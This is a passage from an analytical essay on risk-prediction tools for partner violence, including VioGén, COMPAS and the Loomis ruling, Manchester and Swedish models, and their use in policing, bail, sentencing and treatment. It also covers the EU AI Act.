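Officers keep VioGén's risk level in about 95% of cases, according to a 2014 doctoral thesis and to officials who spoke to the New York Times in 2024. Eticas and Sanz Gallardo take this as a sign that the software makes the decision in practice. Sanz Gallardo attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to judge later information by the first figure one sees. A single word such as "low" also looks more precise than the complicated case behind it.

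The 95% figure is weaker evidence of deference than it seems. Some officers may keep the software's level because they agree with it, and those who think it is too high have to keep it because the rules do not allow a reduction. Two police forces with 1,000 cases each could both keep the software's level in 95% of them, while only one had a problem with deference. In that force, officers would have disagreed with the software in 200 cases but give way in 150 of them after seeing the score. In the other, they disagree in only 50 cases and never give way.

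Eticas also cites a 2020 Spanish article reporting that officers relied on the software more when the pandemic increased their workload. That would be better evidence of deference, since the software had not become more accurate, but Eticas gives no figures.

Finding out whether officers follow the score too often or too rarely requires a record of what they thought before seeing it. The ICO advised West Yorkshire to generate the score only after the officer has assessed the case, and to record every disagreement. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, recommends the same order. A police force that recorded the officer's first grade, the model's score, the final grade and the outcome could count how often officers changed a correct grade to match the score, and how often they kept a wrong grade when the score disagreed. The Manchester finding that some officers'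 extra knowledge improves their predictions while others' makes them worse suggests that both will happen.

When Spanish officers override a score, they can only raise the risk level, and DARAT's developers expect to require stronger evidence for lowering a grade than for raising it. These rules protect victims from an officer who plays down the danger, but they also make it much easier to add flags than to remove them. If a force started with a model like the Manchester forest, which flagged half of all calls when a miss counted as much as ten false alarms, its officers could do little to reduce the number of flags.

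Evidence about judges comes mainly from the United States and from crimes other than intimate partner violence. Albright (2019), summarised by Valdivia and colleagues, examined a risk score for bail in Kentucky and found that judges' decisions differed by the defendant's race even when the score was the same. A score with equal error rates for each group could therefore still lead to unequal detention, and testing the score alone would not reveal this.

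Stevenson and Doleac (2023) found that sentences for rape in Virginia fell after the introduction of a score for the risk of further sexual offences. They suggest that the score made judges more comfortable about being lenient to people in the lowest risk group, because it worked as a second opinion that judges could blame if such a person re-offended. The judge who refused Escarraman an order may have reasoned similarly, while the Basque judge looked at the stalking and disregarded the low score.

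A low score is therefore likely to matter most when the person reading it already prefers the less intrusive decision or has no time to look further. Neither American study was about partner violence, but researchers could test this by giving judges the same partner-violence files with and without a score.

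## Should predictions inform bail, sentencing and treatment?

The argument for giving courts and probation services a model's forecast has four steps:

1. Decisions about bail, sentencing and supervision already rest on forecasts of violence.
2. Models forecast violence better than the people who now make those decisions.
3. A model's designers can choose openly which errors to accept, and outsiders can check the results.
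4. Magistrates, judges and probation officers should therefore have the forecast as advice.

Berk and colleagues take this view of arraignments for domestic violence. Grogger and colleagues make a similar argument about policing, but they propose only that police use forecasts to rank calls and guide protection.

### Does the argument hold?

Bail depends on a forecast. Under the US Bail Reform Act of 1984, danger to the public can be crucial to the decision, and a magistrate often has to judge that danger quickly and with little information. Sentencing is only partly about the future. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on risk scores, lists the purposes of sentencing as deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation (keeping the offender away from others). A man's chance of re-offending does not help a judge decide how much punishment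 he deserves for breaking his partner's arm.

The claim that models forecast better than people has good support in general. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies that compared risk tools with unaided judgement, and conclude that the tools are usually more accurate. They argue that an imperfect tool is often better than none, because the alternative is a human judgement that nobody can inspect. Their working group included staff of Thames Valley Police, one of the forces developing DARAT. For partner violence, the British studies support the claim when models are compared with officers' DASH grades.

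The claim that a random forest would make better release decisions than magistrates is largely untested. The 10% re-arrest rate forecast in Philadelphia applied only to the roughly 40% of people whom the random forest would release. If magistrates had also been told to release only 40%, they would have detained the people who worried them most, and their 20% re-arrest rate would probably have fallen too. A fair test would have both release the same number of people. Berk and colleagues reply to critics that forecasts should be compared with current practice, since no forecast is free of error, and they apply the same standard to fairness and transparency. That is reasonable, but it requires measuring how accurate and fair magistrates are now.

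Models make errors easier to discuss because their designers have to choose how to trade one kind of mistake against another, whereas a magistrate makes that trade without putting it into numbers. From 2018 to 2021, police in Durham, England, used a random forest called HART to sort offenders into three risk levels. Its designers deliberately accepted more "cautious errors", which overestimate the risk, to avoid "dangerous errors", which underestimate it. Critics could object to that choice because they knew about it. But outsiders could check little else, since HART's code does not seem to have been public. Durham gave the model up in 2021, apparently because keeping it up to date and within ethical and legal rules took too many resources.

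Even if the case for using forecasts held up, magistrates would still not know how much weight to give them. Berk and colleagues intend the forecasts to supplement a magistrate's discretion. They suggest that magistrates might follow a forecast unless there is strong evidence against it, or consider it only when the other evidence is inconclusive. A tool's error rates are a much better guide to the results of the first policy than of the second. The researchers also leave open what to do with people forecast to be dangerous, because jail is very expensive and can harm both the accused and the family.

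### Why gains in police protection do not carry over to detention

The best evidence for trained models comes from police data on couples, but courts could not use those models unchanged. The outcome that the Manchester model predicts includes an injury to either partner, which suits an officer deciding which address needs attention. At a bail hearing, using that outcome could mean detaining a man because his partner is likely to attack him.

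False alarms also do far more harm. If a court detained for a year every abuser whom Turner and colleagues' model flagged, it would lock up about five men who would have done no recorded serious harm for every one who would have. That is acceptable only to someone who thinks a serious assault is more than five times as bad as a year's needless imprisonment.

Most detention before trial is also shorter than the period a model covers. If the 16.5% risk among flagged couples were spread evenly over the year, holding 100 such men for two months would prevent about three serious assaults. New violence may come much later. Pham and colleagues followed high-risk men in Canada after their release, and among those arrested or charged again for partner violence, the median time to the new arrest or charge was 471 days. The weeks just after an arrest may be unusually dangerous, for example if the victim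 has just left. In that case a court needs a model trained on those weeks, but the British models predict violence over a whole year.

Detention may also do lasting harm. Kent and colleagues cite emerging evidence that people held before trial are more likely to be convicted, receive harsher sentences and have more contact with the justice system later, even after researchers adjust for differences between cases. If some of that later contact reflects new offending, detention could delay the danger to a partner but make it greater after release.

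A score could more easily help a court choose between milder measures. An order to stay away from the victim's home restricts a harmless man much less than jail, so a court can reasonably impose it at a lower level of risk. Some supporters also want to use scores to keep people out of jail, by giving magistrates evidence for release when there is little other evidence. The Philadelphia forecasts of "no arrest" suit that purpose best. But the killings in Spain after low scores show that a low score can lead people to stop looking for danger.

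### Objections to using scores against the accused

Most of the objections to risk scores in partner-violence cases appear in the case of Eric Loomis, although it did not concern partner violence. Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also said he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The COMPAS risk assessment rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and gave him consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of those years in confinement. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing.

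One objection is that using a score punishes a person for what similar people did. According to the developer's guide, COMPAS predicts the behaviour of groups. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

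Supporters can reply that every forecast about a person relies on comparison with others. A judge who thinks that men who strangle their partners often do it again is also relying on what other men did. Group data are useful in an individual case, since a 30% risk among similar men is real information about one of them. But there is still a moral objection, because unemployment and youth do not make a man more blameworthy and so are poor reasons for a longer sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that risk tools are poorly suited to deciding the length or severity of a sentence. The moral objection is weaker at a bail hearing, where the law makes danger relevant, and weaker still when a high-risk prediction leads only to an offer of help.

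Loomis also objected that COMPAS uses gender. The court replied that men and women re-offend at different rates, so a tool that ignored this would be inaccurate for both. Similarly, Yu and colleagues report that removing sex from the Swedish tool for violent crime would substantially weaken its predictions. But a tool that includes sex would score a man higher than a woman with an identical record. The court did not decide whether this violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because Loomis had not raised the question.

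Critics also object that scores rest on biased police records. Judges have always read the same records, so removing the score would not remove the bias, but it would change who can correct it. A defence lawyer can explain to a judge that officers mistook a woman for the aggressor when she was defending herself, whereas a model simply counts the entry. On the other hand, researchers can measure a model's mistakes across thousands of cases. Kent and colleagues suggest that a good tool can reduce the problem by predicting violent crime instead of crime in general. This helps only partly with partner violence, because so much of it never comes to the attention of the police.

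Loomis's strongest argument was that he could not find out how his score was calculated, because the company that made COMPAS treated its weights as a trade secret. The court answered that he could see the score and check the 21 questions and answers behind it, such as the entry that police had arrested him 12 times. Checking the answers lets a defendant challenge a wrong entry, but it gives him no way to argue that 12 arrests should count for less. The court held that using the score did not violate Loomis's right to due process, and it required future reports to warn judges about the secrecy. This is narrower than upholding the protection of the source code, which is how Kent and colleagues describe the ruling.

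Courts could avoid this problem with partner-violence tools, because models that people can read predict about as well as black boxes. Kent and colleagues raise a counterargument from policing, that people who know the criteria might hide or manipulate them. This worry is serious for questions a suspect answers himself but weak for past charges, which he cannot change. The harder conflict is that when the inputs include the victim's answers, an accused person with a right to contest every input may learn that she told police about his threats. A score built only from police records avoids this risk.

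A risk score based only on records leaves out what the victim knows. Pham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of seven studies in which victims' own predictions had an average AUC of 0.64, similar to some risk tools. However, the British model lost almost no accuracy without the DASH answers, and in the Canadian study a group of items about the victim's concern had an AUC of only 0.50. Research assistants in the Canadian study rated that concern from files, which may preserve little of what the victim told an officer, and their ratings agreed less often on items of this kind. Unlike a forecast, an interview can also uncover unreported offences and establish what help the victim wants.

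Critics also fear that officials will defer to a score, as they suspect Spanish police do with VioGén. Some researchers would welcome more deference. Kent and colleagues cite the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin, who argues that staff who adjust a well-validated score make it less accurate, often by counting the same facts twice. They also cite a study which found that staff adjustments lowered accuracy overall, though raising a score did less damage than lowering it. Kent and colleagues accept adjustments based on facts the tool doesn't include, but want staff to record their reasons.

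### What the Wisconsin ruling allows

The Wisconsin court upheld Loomis's sentence and set limits for later cases.

| Use of a COMPAS score at sentencing | Position in Wisconsin |
|---|---|
| Moving a low-risk offender from prison to an alternative | Allowed as one factor |
| Setting the terms of probation and supervision | Allowed as one factor |
| Judging whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision | Allowed, but the score must not be decisive |
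| Deciding whether an offender goes to prison | Not allowed |
| Deciding how severe the sentence is | Not allowed |

These rules are hard to separate in practice. If a judge diverts some prison-bound offenders because of their low scores, the others go to prison partly because their scores were higher. The judge who sentenced Loomis gave the risk assessment as one reason for ruling out probation.

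A judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Loomis's judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The score was therefore unnecessary, unless he was mistaken about his own reasoning and the safeguard failed. An appeal court cannot tell which happened. A better check would be for the judge to assess the case before seeing the score, as the ICO advised for police officers in West Yorkshire.

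Reports that include a COMPAS score must carry written warnings about its secret method, its reliance on group data, concerns over its treatment of minority offenders, the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin and the fact that COMPAS was developed for corrections staff. The court expected the warnings to change as evidence accumulated. Judges would find it more useful to know how many of the men given a high score committed new violence, which a warning about group data does not include.

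The ruling binds courts in Wisconsin and concerns sentencing. Loomis did not challenge other uses, so it settles nothing about bail.

### Treatment and supervision

A treatment provider needs to know what would make a man less dangerous, and a model built on past records is not designed to identify that. The six strongest predictors in the Philadelphia random forest were the number of prior violent charges, days spent in jail, the total number of charges, age, age at the first adult charge, and prior domestic violence charges. No programme can change any of these, so although such a model can help decide who gets a place, a person still has to decide what treatment each man receives.

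Many correctional services follow the risk-need-responsivity principles. Staff match the intensity of treatment to a person's risk, direct it at changeable problems linked to offending, and adapt it to how the person learns. Applying these principles to partner violence requires knowing which changeable problems are linked to it.

Pham and colleagues looked for these in the files of 251 Canadian men charged with violence against a female partner. They pooled the items of ODARA, SARA and B-SAFER and used factor analysis to sort them into six groups of items that tend to occur together. They then followed 227 of the men for an average of about four years. Of the 220 with usable data on partner violence, 80 (36%) had a new arrest or charge for it.

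| Group of items | AUC for new partner violence |
|---|---|
| Antisocial patterns and psychosocial adjustment | 0.65 |
| Partner-violence and release violations | 0.61 |
| Severe violence and negative attitudes | 0.54 |
| Barriers to support for the victim | 0.53 |
| Threats | 0.51 |
| Victim's concern | 0.50 |

Only the antisocial patterns and the violations predicted re-offending. When the researchers considered all six together, only the antisocial patterns did, and each extra point raised the risk of new partner violence by 8.9%. A man with five more points than another would have about one and a half times the risk. The antisocial patterns cover criminal history and problems in areas such as substance use and work, which also predict crime in general. Pham and colleagues therefore ask whether partner violence needs specialised risk tools at all.

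The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a treatment programme aimed only at attitudes to women might miss the problems most closely linked to re-offending. However, the same group of items covers both a man's past and his present difficulties, so the study cannot show that solving the difficulties would lower the risk. The sample was small and consisted of men whom police had referred for a threat assessment. Many were probably under close supervision, which may have hidden the danger that some of the other items indicated.

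In Sweden, Yu and colleagues propose that services use their scores to decide who gets treatment and how closely to supervise people. Police could refer high-scoring people arrested for domestic violence to local health services for alcohol or drug problems, in addition to the usual legal measures. Yu and colleagues consider false positives tolerable here and would include more people as resources allow.

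About 15% of the people in the Swedish sample used to build the tools had a diagnosed alcohol use disorder. Other things being equal, they committed new violent crimes at 1.36 times the rate of the others. Even if treatment removed that entire difference, violent re-offending in the whole group would fall by only about 5%. The true effect could be larger, because many people who drink heavily never get a diagnosis, and British police recorded alcohol or drug problems in nearly 40% of incidents. It could also be smaller, because the drinking may accompany the violence without causing it. Yu and colleagues cite research in which treating addiction and mental illness reduced re-offending. Their tool for domestic violence is the less accurate one, so a service that used it to ration treatment places would often choose the wrong people.

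Referring a man to treatment because of a false positive does little harm only if the treatment is voluntary. Under the new court orders in England and Wales, a man who did not need a programme could go to prison for missing it.

The evidence that treatment programmes work is weaker than the case for matching them to risk. Pham and colleagues cite findings that programmes for abusers work better when they follow the risk-need-responsivity principles, but add that this research is fairly new and that substantial questions remain. Yu and colleagues cite a study in Taiwan in which about half of the high-risk offenders who had completed domestic violence treatment were violent again within three months. This alone does not prove that the treatment failed, since the men might have done worse without it.

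It is also unclear who benefits most from treatment. Some abusers are violent only at home, while others are violent everywhere. Pham and colleagues report that the severity of past violence may predict new partner violence only among the generally violent men. A programme may likewise help one type and do little for another, which an overall risk score would not show. To find out, researchers would have to compare treated and untreated men of each type, as the Manchester researchers did for criminal charges.

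Prediction is better suited to supervision because probation staff can revise a forecast. Yukhnenko, Blackwood and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences*, used Swedish registers to follow 59,676 people with community sentences for any kind of crime. Their tool, OxMore, predicts reoffending over the next two years, first at sentencing and then every 30 days for three years. It uses recent events, such as a psychiatric hospital admission or becoming a victim of violence, and separates the effects of an event in the past week, in the past month and at any time since the sentence. It also accounts for the usual fall in risk as a person goes longer without offending.

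For violent re-offending, OxMore ranked people correctly 74% of the time and outperformed models that did not update their information. A probation officer could use its forecasts to reduce supervision for people who are doing well, which a score based on old convictions would never justify. But the registers recorded employment and housing only once a year, so some of this information was up to a year old. Nobody has tested the tool on partner violence, where the most important event might be a separation, which no register records. If hospital visits led to stricter supervision, some people might stop asking for help.

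### Police bodies, victims' organisations and researchers

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, accepts that AI could inform decisions at the scene or in the later management of offenders, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025). The college does not believe that existing models can replace the first interview with the victim or wholly replace professional judgement. It recommends that officers at the scene use DARA, which relies on open questions.

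This position is sound on the interview, for the reasons given above. It is less convincing on judgement, because officers using DASH have a poor forecasting record. The college could keep the interview and still use a model's score to decide which victims an officer calls back first.

Refuge (2025), a British charity that supports victims, welcomed a government review of DASH. It would accept a new tool if evidence showed that the tool was more effective and all services adopted it. It also insists that there is no such thing as a "low-risk" domestic abuse case and that every survivor deserves support. The figures partly support this, because the British model did not flag most of the victims who later suffered serious harm. But risk differs widely between couples, and a service with too few staff has to prioritise. Refuge wants more money for frontline services, which would reduce the harm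 done by every wrong score.

Aislinn Conrad, a University of Iowa researcher and former social worker, published a framework in October 2026 for using AI in agencies that deal with child abuse, partner violence and elder abuse. According to the Iowa Now article *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026), she recommends that families and survivors have a say in how an agency uses AI, understand why a system has flagged them and be able to contest the decision. She also recommends that agencies audit a system for bias before using it and regularly afterwards, and use it to find housing, childcare and other services for people instead of watching them more closely.

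Conrad's concern about surveillance comes from child protection work in rural Kansas, where she wondered whether poor children suffered more abuse or just came to the agencies' attention more often. The same doubt applies to police records of partner violence. Her framework is harder to apply in a criminal court, where a woman who fears the accused may object that his score is too low while he objects that it is too high. A woman who wants her partner home may instead object to a high score, as he does.

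### The law in the European Union

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime that is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

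Recital 42, part of the act's preamble, explains that because of the presumption of innocence, officials should judge people on their actual behaviour. Its examples of personal characteristics include place of residence, level of debt and number of children. Some partner-violence tools use similar information. ODARA adds a point if a couple has more than one child, and the British model counts incidents in the neighbourhood.

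That would not make such tools illegal in the EU, because the word "solely" greatly narrows the ban. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as explained in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, other elements can take a system outside the ban only if they are real, substantial and meaningful, and the organisations that supply and use the system must document their reasoning. When a woman reports an assault, an officer has evidence of an actual crime and normally reviews the score, so a tool used at that stage is probably lawful. An automatic score from a man's file, with no new incident and no human review, would probably fall under the ban. A bail forecast is somewhere in between, because the exception concerns involvement in a past crime, while the forecast concerns what the accused will do next.

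Tools outside the ban face other duties. Annex III of the act classes as high-risk the systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of offending or re-offending when the assessment does not rest solely on profiling. The requirements for high-risk systems include good-quality training data, technical documentation and human oversight. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The new date for this category is 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms, and a grace period covers some older systems. The postponement does not affect the ban on forecasts based solely on profiling, which is already in force.

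The same regulation makes it easier to test tools for bias. Under the new Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a developer may in exceptional cases use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. The developer may do this only if other data would be inadequate, must not share the sensitive data with anyone else, and must delete it once the bias is corrected or the storage period ends. This removes one obstacle to comparing error rates between groups, but it does not help where police did not record ethnicity.

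Privacy law already applies to these predictions. The Dutch justice ministry told the country's probation service to adjust or stop using OxRec, a re-offending score that the service ran about 44,000 times a year. An investigation had found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broke privacy law. Seena Fazel, who co-wrote the Swedish domestic violence study, also helped to develop OxRec.

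The AI Act does not apply to police in Britain or courts in the United States. Even in the EU, it does not cover an officer who scores ODARA's 13 items by hand, although a judge may give that score the same weight as a computer's forecast.
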